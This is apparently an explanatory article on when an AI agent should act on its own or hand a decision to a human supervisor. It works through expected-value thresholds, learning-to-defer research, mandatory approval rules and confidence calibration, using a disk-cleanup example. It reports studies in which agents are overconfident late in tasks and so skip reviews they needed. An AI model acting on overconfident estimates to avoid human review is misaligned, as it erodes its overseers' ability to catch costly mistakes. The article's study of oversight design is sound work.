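# When an AI agent should act and when it should hand the decision to a human supervisor

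## The decision to act or hand over

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over time and works out its own steps. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and changes its plan when something unexpected happens. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) defines an agent as having a goal, a memory, an interface through which it observes and acts, and a "policy generator" that produces a course of action while the system is running. The policy generator separates an agent from older automation. A script that clears temporary files every night follows steps that a programmer wrote and could check in advance. But an agent told to keep the databases running will take steps that nobody wrote in advance, so nobody has approved them.

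An agent's supervisor is a person who can answer its requests and overrule it. A supervisor who checked every step would redo much of the agent's work, so part of the system, called the meta-controller, determines whether the agent goes ahead with each action it proposes or the supervisor decides. The meta-controller can be a few lines of code around the agent, a separate model, or a stage in the agent's own reasoning.

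The meta-controller also works within limits that other people have set. Foster distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent that can delete a database may not have permission to do so. If the agent lacks authority, the meta-controller does not need to weigh whether it should act. The hard cases are those where the agent has permission to act but might still do better to let someone else decide.

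### The filling disk

This section uses one example throughout, with invented figures. An agent that maintains a company's servers finds that the disk under a database is filling up. Once the disk is full, the database will accept no new records. The agent proposes deleting a set of old log files that nothing seems to need any more. If a backup server does still need them, the deletion will break the backup, and fixing it will cost the company $2,000. An on-call engineer could review the proposal first.

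| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accuracy: the probability that the agent decides this case correctly | p | 0.95 |
| Supervisor accuracy: the same probability for the engineer | h | 0.99 |
| Error cost: the loss when the wrong action goes ahead, whoever chose it | L | $2,000 |
| Attention cost: the value of the engineer's time spent on one request | c | $20 |

Both accuracies are specific to this case, since an agent that is right 95 percent of the time over a month of mixed work may be nearly certain about one repair and close to guessing about the next. The example leaves out two other costs for now. The delay cost (w) is the expected loss that builds up while a request waits for an answer. The cost to other requests (x) is the delay a request causes for those behind it in the engineer's queue.

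### Acting, asking, handing over, stopping

If the agent acts, it deletes the files, and the engineer may read about it afterwards in a log. The outcome depends only on p.

The agent could instead ask the engineer whether the backup server still reads these logs, then make the decision itself, taking the reply into account. A good answer may raise p well above 0.95, but the agent is still responsible for any mistake in the decision.

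Handing over (also "deferring" or "escalating") passes the decision to the engineer, who can approve the deletion, change it or refuse it. From then on, h matters instead of p. People confuse handing over with asking because both are usually phrased as questions. An agent hands over the decision when it writes "May I delete these files?" but only asks for information when it writes "Which server reads these files?" The arithmetic differs because, after the engineer answers the second question, the agent still has to draw its own conclusion, which may be wrong.

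Handing over also does not guarantee a decision. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011, first published 2002) assume in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that an agent that transfers control cannot be sure when the answer will come or how good it will be. If the agent sent the request by email, it may not even know whether the person has read it.

If the agent stops, it drops the repair and sends no request, so nobody is deciding what to do. Stopping is the cautious choice when the action wasn't needed, but here the disk keeps filling and the database will eventually refuse new records. A sound comparison has to count that loss against stopping, just as it counts a botched deletion against acting.

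### Why simple rules fail

Always asking is expensive and can make the results worse, even though it looks like the safest rule. Every fifty requests cost $1,000 of the engineer's time, and much of that money is spent approving actions the engineer would have chosen anyway. If the agent is right 999 times in 1,000 on a routine job, while the engineer, glancing at an unfamiliar screen, is right 99 times in 100, handing the job over leads to ten times as many mistakes. People who approve one request after another also tend to approve with less care, a problem known as approval fatigue. Scerri and colleagues faced a practical limit on asking with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants for a research group. The users had information that the assistants lacked, but constantly asking for it would have been too disruptive.

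An agent that never asks saves all of that time but doesn't benefit from the engineer's better judgement. Over a hundred repairs like the one on the filling disk, the agent would get about five wrong and the engineer about one. Asking would therefore prevent about four broken backups, saving $8,000 and using $2,000 of the engineer's time. As long as waiting costs little, an agent that never asks loses money on this kind of case.

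Asking whenever the agent is unsure is more reasonable, but this rule doesn't account for the stakes. Scerri and colleagues attribute a rule of this type to Gunderson and Martin, who in 1999 had the agent give up control whenever its uncertainty was high. Suppose the agent is just as unsure, at 0.95, about restarting an internal dashboard, where a mistake costs $50. Over a hundred such restarts, the engineer would again prevent four mistakes, but that would save only $200 and take the same $2,000 of the engineer's time. The rule can also keep the agent from asking when it should. An agent that asks only below 0.99 will go ahead at 0.995 with an action that could cost a million dollars, even if a specialist who is right 999 times in 1,000 is free to review it. And sometimes the supervisor knows no more than the agent, so asking doesn't help even though the agent is right to be unsure.

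Another rule is to hand over the decision whenever a wrong one could do significant harm. Scerri and colleagues also describe earlier systems that worked this way. On a database server, nearly any command could do significant harm under some circumstances, so an agent following this rule would ask about nearly every command, however certain it was.

These rules don't compare losses. The expected value of automation is the expected loss from handing over minus the expected loss from acting, and the agent should act when it is positive. For given stakes, supervisor accuracy and price of the supervisor's time, this comparison sets a threshold for p above which the agent acts without asking. Unlike a fixed confidence rule, the threshold changes when any of these change.

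Fixed rules are still useful alongside the calculation because a supervisor can predict their results. When Scerri and colleagues put their assistants into daily use, some users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them, whatever the result of the calculation. The designers added constraints that let users forbid or require particular actions. Foster similarly argues, on safety grounds, that designers should enforce the most important limits in a small trusted mechanism outside the policy generator, because they cannot check in advance every plan the generator might produce. Within those limits, the agent uses the expected value of automation to decide whether to act or hand over.

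### From character readers to fleets of agents

The idea that a machine should sometimes decline to decide is older than software agents. Chow (1957) treated machine reading of printed characters as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine declines to name the character. In 1970 he published a general account of the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a much later paper, credits that 1970 work with the cost-based model of rejection.

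*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states Chow's rule. The machine computes the probability of each possible class given what it has observed, and picks the most probable one. If that class's probability is below a threshold t, the machine rejects the case and makes no decision. The best t depends on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection. Raising t reduces errors but increases rejections.

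They also derive a limit on how many cases the rule can reject. Each rejected case has a chance of error greater than 1 − t, so if the machine were forced to answer every case, its error rate would be at least (1 − t) times the rejection rate. The rejection rate can therefore be no larger than this forced error rate divided by 1 − t. A machine that would be wrong on 5 percent of all cases can reject at most half of them at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.99 the calculated limit exceeds 100 percent, so the machine could reject every case. If every case had a probability of 0.95, like the filling disk, a threshold of 0.9 would reject none of them and a threshold of 0.99 would reject them all. A modest change in the threshold can thus overwhelm the people who receive the rejected cases.

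Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities and a known loss for each rejection, and both are hard to get. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Assuming a known loss may be reasonable for a character reader, because a clerk can type in each doubtful letter with about the same effort. When an engineer has to handle the rejection, the loss depends on her time, the damage done while the request waits, and the chance that she gets it wrong herself.

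In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz of Microsoft Research addresses the demands software places on human attention. The paper describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside Outlook, reading a user's email and offering to schedule meetings. A text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted help with the message on the screen. It was initially trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, depending on which had the highest expected utility. This gave two probability thresholds: below the lower one LookOut did nothing, between the two it asked, and above the upper one it opened the calendar and filled in its guess.

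Horvitz let the thresholds depend on circumstances. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone deep in another task, so the probability needed for action is higher. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, so the probability needed is lower. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew after a wait that depended on how likely the user was to want the service. It could therefore act, ask or stop, but its uncertainty was about what the user wanted. In the server example, the company's goal of a working database is known, but the agent may still be wrong about the log files.

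*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a companion paper that first appeared in 1999, weighs the benefit of an alert against the disruption it causes. It calls human attention "the most valuable and scarcest commodity" in human-computer interaction. The system it describes estimated what the user was doing from the calendar, the sounds in the office and the activity on the computer, then averaged the disruption an alert would cause over the possible activities. It calculated the benefit by multiplying the rate at which losses would build up while a message lay unread by the time the alert would save. An alert therefore had little benefit if the user would have found the message unprompted in two minutes. The paper also considers bundling several messages into one alert, which takes longer to read but interrupts only once.

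Scerri and colleagues cite the alerting paper as the source of the rule that an agent should transfer a decision when doing so has the higher expected utility. That reading is generous, because Horvitz and colleagues studied a different decision, which was when to show a person a message. "Deferring" in their paper means postponing the alert, whereas here it means handing over the decision. The drawbacks they weighed still apply well enough.

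In research on adjustable autonomy, agents vary how much they decide for themselves and transfer control to people or other agents when the situation calls for it. Scerri and colleagues objected that agents using earlier methods chose once whether to act or hand over the decision, then stuck to that choice. An agent that handed over would keep waiting even if no answer came and the delay held up other members of its team. They proposed that agents instead plan a sequence of steps. An agent might try to decide by itself, accept a small penalty for postponing the joint task if it could not, and only then turn to a person. In their experiments, agents decided more for themselves when the penalty for postponing was very low or very high, and handed over more when it was in between.

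The agents of 2026 take on a wider range of tasks than these systems did, and more of them can run at once under one person. Foster argues that this changes the supervisor's job from issuing commands to deciding which agents deserve scrutiny. He writes that close supervision may be feasible with one agent but is not with hundreds. He bases this on the nature of continuous operation and gives no measurements of where the limit lies. But the older calculations dealt with one program and one user, so they don't fit even a handful of agents. When several agents share the on-call engineer, how much a request about the filling disk burdens her depends on what the other agents are asking her at the same moment.

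## Comparing the expected value of acting and handing over

With one decision to make and nobody else in the engineer's queue, the comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic. An agent that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a wrong action costs L. Its expected loss, meaning the average over many cases like this one, is:

(1 − p)L

Handing over doesn't remove the chance of a mistake, because the engineer is wrong with probability 1 − h. The company also pays for her time, whatever she decides, and bears any loss that builds up before she answers. The expected loss from handing over is therefore:

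(1 − h)L + c + w

Subtracting the expected loss from acting gives the expected value of automation:

(p − h)L + c + w

The agent should act when this is positive, which happens when:

p > h − (c + w)/L

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose the engineer answers at once, so that w is zero. Deleting the files costs $100 on average, which is 5 percent of $2,000. Handing over costs $20 for the engineer's mistakes and $20 for her time. The agent's mistakes therefore cost $80 more than the engineer's, while acting saves $20 of her time. The expected value of automation is −$80 + $20 = −$60, so the agent should hand over. The threshold gives the same result, because it is 0.99 − 20/2,000 = 0.98 and the agent's accuracy is only 0.95.

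Horvitz found his thresholds by plotting the two options as straight lines and finding where they cross. For the disk, the expected loss from acting falls from $2,000 at p = 0 to $0 at p = 1. The expected loss from handing over is $40 at every p, so the lines cross at p = 0.98.

The table below changes one of the invented figures at a time and keeps the agent's accuracy at 0.95.

| Change to the example | Threshold for p | Expected value of automation | Better choice |
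|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | −$60 | Hand over |
| L = $200 | 0.89 | +$12 | Act |
| L = $20,000 | 0.989 | −$780 | Hand over |
| h = 0.96 | 0.95 | $0 | Either |
| h = 0.90 | 0.89 | +$120 | Act |
| c = $5 | 0.9875 | −$75 | Hand over |
| c = $100 | 0.94 | +$20 | Act |

Raising the stakes tenfold moves the threshold only from 0.98 to 0.989. Larger losses make the cost of the engineer's time matter less, but they don't make her more accurate, so the threshold rises towards h and never passes it. Lowering the stakes has a much bigger effect. At $200, even an agent that is wrong one time in ten should go ahead, because a review would prevent an average of $18 in losses and cost $20.

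### A supervisor who is never wrong

If the supervisor is always right and waiting does no harm, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive this threshold for agents built on language models in *Act or Escalate?*. If the cost of a mistake, L, is four times the cost of a request, c, the agent should act when p is above 0.75. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of p raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further.

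The paper defines the correct answer as whatever the human prefers, so its supervisor cannot be wrong. That definition suits a question like which of two films a person would rate more highly. It suits the filling disk less well, because whether the backup server needs the log files doesn't depend on what the engineer thinks. Treating her as perfect would raise the threshold for acting from 0.98 to 0.99. An agent with an accuracy of 0.985 would then hand over when it should act, and lose $10 on average each time.

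Chow's rule for character recognition has the same form. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the rule's threshold as 1 − c, where c is the constant cost of a rejection. The paper measures costs in units of one error, so its c corresponds to c/L here.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove in *Predict Responsibly* that if the supervisor's expected loss from mistakes is the same on every case, it can be added to the constant cost of a rejection. The engineer's mistakes cost $20 on average and her time costs $20, so a rejection costs $40 and the threshold is again 1 − 40/2,000 = 0.98. Chow's rule goes wrong when the supervisor is better at some cases than at others, as nearly every supervisor is.

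### Why uncertainty is not enough

Suppose an outside vendor's undocumented program wrote the log files, and the agent's accuracy drops to 70 percent. The engineer has never seen the program either and also gets such cases right 70 percent of the time, so her approval doesn't make the deletion any safer. Acting now costs $600 on average and handing over costs $620, so asking is no longer worthwhile, even though the agent is much less sure than before. Compressing the files instead of deleting them may well be better than either option.

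In a medical example from Madras and colleagues, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at spotting the kind without pigment, so it learns to pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting it, patients would do better with the model's uncertain prediction.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem between two pieces of software. In a cascade, a small model answers first and can pass the case to a larger, more expensive one. The paper proves that the small model should pass a case on only if the larger model's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of using the larger model. In the notation used here, it should hand over when h − p exceeds c/L, which is the same threshold with no delay.

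Many cascades use only the small model's confidence to decide whether to pass a case to a larger model. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the best rule if the small model is least confident where the larger model has the biggest advantage. That holds, for example, when the larger model is equally accurate on everything. It can fail when the larger model is a specialist, because the small model may be unsure about cases outside that specialism and pass them on anyway. The same problem arises when an agent hands a network fault to an on-call engineer who knows databases. Confidence also misleads when the labels are so noisy that both models can only guess, because the cascade then runs the larger model just to get another guess.

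*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to tasks with many steps. In these tasks, whether a wrong move now would change the outcome matters more than how likely the whole task is to fail. If the task will probably fail whatever anyone does at this step, the agent has little reason to interrupt a person about it.

### Learning to defer

To use the threshold, the meta-controller needs an h for each case, and nobody will write one down for every request. Learning to defer is a way of training a model on past cases so that it learns both what to answer and when to leave the answer to a person. Madras and colleagues train the model to minimise the loss of the whole system, which they add up over all cases:

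sum of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + γ)]

Here s is 0 when the model decides and 1 when it hands the case to the person, and γ is a fixed penalty for handing over. Chow's approach uses a constant in place of the person's loss. Because this formula uses the actual loss, the model can learn to keep a hard case that the person would get wrong and to hand over a fairly easy one that the person would almost certainly get right.

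Mozannar and Sontag split the system into a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which chooses who answers. They train both on cases that come with the correct answer and the expert's answer. If there is no penalty for asking, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general penalty, with a weight for an expert's mistake, which corresponds to L, and a fixed amount for consulting the expert, which corresponds to c.

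Training the two parts together can also let the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier fitted to both groups may do badly on both, but if the larger group is left to the expert, the classifier can do well on the smaller one. In 200 randomly generated problems of this kind, their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a method that trains separate models of the task and the expert and compares their confidence. They saw this advantage only when they trained the classifier to ignore cases the expert got right. With their other settings, the two methods performed about equally.

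They also used photographs labelled by crowdworkers, simulating an average worker who was right about 95 percent of the time, but 91 percent on cats and 98 percent on horses. The system that learned to defer reached 96.3 percent accuracy, against 95.1 percent for the system that compared confidence. But it sent 48 percent of the photographs to the simulated worker, compared with 21 percent for the other system, and the experiment put no penalty on asking. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the extra requests shows that those requests are worthwhile only if the loss from each is less than about 4 percent of the loss from a mistake. That is true for the filling disk, at 1 percent, but not for the internal dashboard, at 40 percent.

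A company that rents its language model may be unable to retrain it alongside a rejector. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate controller, which estimates the expected utility of each kind of next step and picks the best one available. The basic objective also puts no limit on how many cases go to the expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites several extensions, including methods for several experts, for experts who vary over time and for controlling each expert's workload.

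### Where the choice of decider matters

Comparing average accuracy can miss much of the benefit of a meta-controller. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines the detection of diabetic eye damage from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors were wrong about 5.5 percent of the time and an algorithm about 4 percent. A hospital that compared only those averages would give the algorithm every case.

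Raghu and colleagues instead ranked the photographs by the doctors' estimated error minus the algorithm's, and gave the algorithm those with the largest difference. With the best split, the error rate fell to about 3.5 percent. The algorithm had made no mistakes on roughly 40 percent of the photographs, and its error rate was far above its average on a small set that could go to doctors. Some of the improvement came from using the doctors' saved effort to have several of them look at each remaining photograph. A company with one engineer on call can't have several people review each case, so it should expect a smaller improvement.

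Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that routing cases between deciders helps only when they differ in performance or cost. They measure the possible gain as the accuracy from choosing the best decider for each type of case, divided by the accuracy from choosing at random. When all deciders are equally accurate on every type, the ratio is 1, so routing can't improve accuracy. Likewise, if p equals h on every case, only c + w remains in the threshold formula, and the agent should always act.

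The theorem behind this conclusion is fairly weak. It proves only that differences between deciders produce a gain of a given size in some problems. Choosing at random is also an easy standard to beat. If one decider is best at everything, the ratio is above 1 even though always using that decider works as well as routing.

The gain from dividing questions between people and a model can be small, as their own pilot study shows. Twenty people correctly answered about 80 percent of elementary, 55 percent of high-school and 44 percent of college mathematics questions. Llama-3-70B, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 62, 44 and 51 percent at the same levels. Giving the model only the college questions would raise the overall average to 62 percent, from about 60 percent when people answer everything.

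In the main study, 80 people could answer each question themselves or pass it to a model. They earned ten points for a correct answer and lost three points each time they used the model. If the model's correct answers also earned ten points, its lead on college questions was worth only 0.7 points per question, less than the three-point deduction, so the average participant would have done best by never using it. Participants who chose freely got 58 percent right, slightly less than the pilot group got without help. Suggestions about when to pass a question on raised accuracy to about 61 percent.

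Bhatt and colleagues account for cost by dividing each decider's estimated accuracy by its price. This ratio is poorly suited to expensive mistakes because it omits L, the cost of an error. A cheap enough agent would score highest whether an error cost $50 or $50 million.

### What the average leaves out

Suppose the agent wants to delete what looks like a spare copy of the customer records. If it is the only copy, the company loses $50 million. At those stakes, a $20 review by an engineer pays for itself if the engineer is more accurate than the agent by four in ten million. Nobody can measure a difference that small. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a mistake. The calculation therefore rests on a guess about who is more accurate. It makes sense to guess in the engineer's favour, because an unnecessary review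 wastes only $20, while skipping a necessary one could lose the company $50 million.

Expected value also treats one loss of $50 million as equal to 25,000 broken backups at $2,000 each. A company might be able to pay for the backups over many years but go bankrupt from the single loss. Setting L higher to reflect this doesn't solve the problem, because the threshold still can't rise above h.

Raghu and colleagues allow extra weight on the algorithm's mistakes, since automated errors may be harder to find and correct. If the company counts the agent's mistakes double, the threshold for the filling disk rises from 0.98 to 0.99. If it counts them four times, the threshold is 0.995, and the engineer decides even some cases that the agent is more likely to get right. *Agents' Last Doubt* similarly gives critical errors a penalty separate from the cost of interaction. Someone has to choose these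 weights, and there is no obvious way to check the choice.

The comparison can still work when nobody can price the loss, because it only requires knowing whether the loss exceeds a threshold. With no delay, handing over has the higher expected value when L is greater than c/(h − p), which is $20/0.04 = $500 for the filling disk. Suppose the logs might contain patients' medical details that a court has ordered the company to keep. Nobody knows the dollar cost of destroying them, but few people would put it below $500. The threshold stops helping when the engineer is barely better than the agent. If h − p is only 1 in 10,000, the loss has to exceed $200,000, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it does.

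Duties are different because they concern who decides. If a law or contract requires a person to make a certain decision, an agent that makes it breaks the rule even if it decides correctly. One could count the breach as a fixed loss whenever the agent acts. Handing over the filling disk costs $40 on average, so a loss of more than $40 would make handing over the better choice even if the agent were never wrong.

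### Mandatory approval

For decisions like these, a fixed rule is better than a fresh calculation each time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, describes a robot that plans its own route but needs authorization for a safety-critical manipulation. The type of action triggers the request, however confident the robot is. This protects against mistakes that the calculation can't reveal. An agent that mistakes the only copy of the records for a spare will overestimate p and may conclude that it doesn't need to ask.

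Bhatt and colleagues write such a rule as a filter that removes every non-human decider from high-risk cases before the remaining deciders are compared. They present this as a simplified version of the European Union's AI Act, citing the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 rather than the final law. However, a rule can require a person in the loop without requiring that person to make every decision. Letting an engineer watch the agent and stop it could meet a company's duty of oversight, but not a duty to have her decide.

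Human approval should be mandatory, whatever the expected value of acting, when the law or another duty reserves the decision for a person, or when one mistake could do damage that the organisation can't undo or withstand. The rule also has to define these actions in a way that software can reliably recognise. Defining them by their effects is better than listing particular commands, because an agent that needs permission to delete a file might otherwise overwrite it with an empty one.

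The rule costs the company the expected value of automation whenever the agent should have acted. Suppose the rule covers all log deletions, including 1,000 routine ones. On these, the agent is again right 999 times in 1,000 and the engineer 99 times in 100. Her time reviewing them costs $20,000, and her nine extra mistakes cost another $18,000. Bhatt and colleagues likewise note that accuracy falls when a constraint rules out the best decider.

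A narrower rule, requiring review only for data that might have no other copy, is much cheaper. If such cases come up 200 times a year, the reviews cost $4,000 a year. That is worth spending if the reviews reduce the yearly chance of the $50 million loss by more than 1 in 12,500. They can do that only if the engineer reads the requests carefully, which is less likely if she also has to approve every routine log deletion.

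## Estimating the chance that the agent is right

The agent whose disk is filling up should hand the decision to a supervisor because its accuracy, 0.95, is below the threshold of 0.98. But a meta-controller never observes that accuracy. It uses an estimate of p, and language models often overestimate their chance of being right.

Suppose the agent reports a 0.985 chance of being right about deletions like this one but is right 95 percent of the time. The meta-controller calculates the expected value of automation as (0.985 − 0.99) × $2,000 + $20 = $10, so the agent acts. The true expected value is still −$60, so the company loses an average of $60 per deletion compared with handing the decision to a supervisor, or $6,000 over a hundred deletions. This loss would not appear in the meta-controller's own figures.

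A wrong estimate costs money only when it and the true p fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the agent reported 0.97, it would still be overconfident, but it would correctly hand over the decision. When the estimate is on the wrong side, the average loss is L times the distance from the true p to the threshold, here $2,000 × 0.03 = $60. Underconfidence can cost less, as with the agent in the previous section that lost only $10 by handing over at an accuracy of 0.985. Shaikh (2026) proves in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that if the threshold is the point where both options cost the same, the average loss cannot exceed L times the average error in the estimate. For the disk, this limit is $2,000 × 0.035 = $70.

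### What the agent has to be right about

Unlike a single deletion, a step in a long task can be hard to score as right or wrong, because several actions may be acceptable. For this reason, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) also estimates the success of a coding agent's whole run.

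The agent's chance of finishing the whole task can't simply replace p in the threshold formula. An agent with a 60 percent chance of finishing a long repair may have a 99 percent chance of being right about its next command. If the meta-controller compared 0.60 with a threshold of 0.98, it would hand over nearly every command. The probability and the loss have to refer to the same event, so if p is the chance that the whole repair succeeds, L has to be the loss from a failed repair.

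Multiplying the confidence for each step doesn't reliably give the confidence for the whole task. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 0.25, but if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the task could succeed half the time, if the steps succeed together, or never, if one succeeds only when the other fails. In an experiment with simulated household tasks, the product of the success rates for the first 20 steps was 0.49, but 62 percent of runs completed those steps without a mistake.

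### Where estimates come from

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the prompt telling the model to write a confidence between 0 and 100 next to each action. The meta-controller adds this instruction. The method takes one extra line of text per step and works with any model, including one that a company rents. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* replaces a missing number with 0.5, which is below a threshold of 0.98, so the decision goes to the supervisor. Stated confidence is often too high, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on human preferences can make this worse.

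Token probabilities offer another signal. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The meta-controller can average the logarithms of these probabilities, or calculate their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many alternatives. This takes almost no extra computation, but as Shaikh notes, many rented models provide the probabilities only after the text is finished or not at all. The signal also measures uncertainty about wording, since "Delete the logs" and "remove the log files" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Longer answers accumulate more improbable tokens, so a score can appear to detect mistakes when it mostly measures length.

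Repeated sampling avoids some of these problems. The meta-controller gives the model the same request several times, with some randomness, and measures how often the answers agree. Methods based on semantic entropy first group answers that mean the same thing. If nine answers out of ten are to delete the logs, the raw estimate is 0.9. Taking ten samples at each of 20 steps requires 200 generations. The agent also can't repeat a whole run to see whether it ends the same way, because the first run has already deleted the logs.

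Agreement is harder to measure for commands than for sentences. Commands with different text may do the same thing, while changing one character in a file path may change what a command does. Agreement also doesn't rule out a shared mistake. If the model wrongly believes that the backup server keeps its own copy of the logs, all ten samples may agree on the deletion. Asking ten agents with similar training isn't much better, because they may make the same errors, as Lin and colleagues warn.

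A trained predictor learns to turn signals from a run into a probability of success, using past runs whose outcomes are known. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses token probabilities from every step, where earlier methods typically used only those from the final action. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* also uses the numbers that the network computes internally, which requires access to the model itself. Labelling the past runs takes the most work, because someone has to establish whether each one succeeded. If an agent deleted logs, for example, it may not be clear whether the run succeeded until someone tries to restore a backup. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) proposes a method that needs no labelled runs. Trained predictors become unreliable when new work differs from the runs they learned from.

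### Calibration and discrimination

An estimator is calibrated if its scores match how often the agent is right, so that the agent gets 90 percent of the cases rated at 0.9 right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. An estimator can have either property without the other.

Suppose the agent faces a hundred cases like the filling disk and would get 95 right. An estimator that reports 0.95 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but it gives good and bad deletions the same score. Every score is below the 0.98 threshold, so the engineer reviews all hundred cases, at an expected cost of $4,000. Another estimator reports 0.999 for the 95 right decisions and 0.99 for the five wrong ones. It ranks them perfectly, but every score is above the threshold, so the agent acts every time and breaks five backups, which costs $10,000.

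The ranking is still useful because the company can correct the scores by replacing each one with how often the agent was right at that score in the past. With the corrected scores, only the five bad deletions go to the engineer, and the expected cost falls to $200. This correction can't help the estimator that gives every repair the same score.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing and the constant estimator both get an AUROC of 0.5, while the other estimator gets 1.

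To measure calibration, researchers sort the scores into bins and average the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate in each bin. With ten equal-width bins, every score from 0.9 to 1 falls into the same bin, but the decision about the disk depends on the difference between 0.97 and 0.99. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* separates high scores better by using bins with roughly equal numbers of cases.

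The Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), reflects both properties. Shaikh recommends minimising it and treating calibration error only as a warning, because a calibrated estimator may still leave out useful evidence. But the Brier score doesn't include the losses that result from the decision. The two estimators above have almost the same score, 0.0475 and 0.0490, but after correction, using one leads to twenty times as much loss as using the other.

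### How well agents predict their own success

Lin and colleagues tested the confidence that agents stated as they worked. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions that required combining facts from several articles. It had at most six steps to search and answer, and at every step it estimated its chance of getting the final answer right. The researchers then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model. For longer tasks, they used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has 50 steps to complete a chore. Two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempted 512 and 416 episodes, respectively.

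The table gives the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. A positive number means overconfidence.

| Agent and task | Success rate | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

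All four agents were much too confident towards the end, although Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 observations. This was partly because successful household runs finished early, so most runs still going after 40 steps were failing, and the models didn't lower their forecasts enough.

A predictor that used only the step number did better than stated confidence on the household tasks. Its AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for stated confidence. Llama's figure is well below chance, so its confidence tended to be higher in the runs that failed. A meta-controller that handed over Llama's least confident runs would have done worse than one that chose at random. But on the questions, Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, and for Qwen2.5-32B the difference was too small to show which was better. Before relying on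 stated confidence, a company should check that it beats the step number on its own tasks.

Averages over all steps can hide these errors. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, but the overall calibration error of 0.125 doesn't show this change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Correcting all the forecasts with a single formula reduced the overall error to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence. For Llama, the correction reduced the calibration error to below 0.001 by giving nearly every run the same forecast, which made the forecasts as uninformative as those of the estimator that reports 0.95 for every repair.

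Calibration improved with only a few labelled runs. On the questions, forecasts corrected with 25 labelled runs were better than the uncorrected ones in about three quarters of the researchers' resamples, and forecasts corrected with 200 were almost always better. More labels did not improve the ranking.

A warning is only useful if someone can still act on it. ALFWorld includes a planner that calculates how far an agent is from finishing, which makes it possible to identify the first step that set the agent back. On average, this step came 35 percent of the way through the episode for Qwen and 20 percent for Llama. Qwen's confidence in that step averaged 0.86, and Llama's averaged 0.84. Llama's usual confidence in a step seems to have been about 0.85, so its confidence in its first mistake was hardly different from usual.

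In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later regained the progress it had lost, but only 10 percent of Qwen's runs and 8 percent of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents spent undoing their mistakes. That is plausible with a limit of 50 steps, but harder chores probably also produce both more mistakes and more failures. The researchers didn't test whether handing over at the first mistake would have saved the run. Their results suggest that a meta-controller can't wait for the agent's own forecast to fall. It is uncertain how far this applies to stronger models, because Gemini attempted only the short task and needed fewer than three steps on average.

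### Updating the estimate as the agent works

Shaikh's method, Bayesian self-escalation, keeps a running estimate of the chance of eventual success. As in the cascades described earlier, a small model can hand the task to a larger, stronger one, but here it can do so partway through its answer. No person takes part, so the cost of running the larger model replaces the attention cost c, and that model's accuracy replaces h.

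While the small model writes, the method reads a signal from each token, such as its entropy, and compares how common that signal was in past runs that succeeded and in those that failed:

new odds of success = old odds × (frequency in successful runs ÷ frequency in failed runs)

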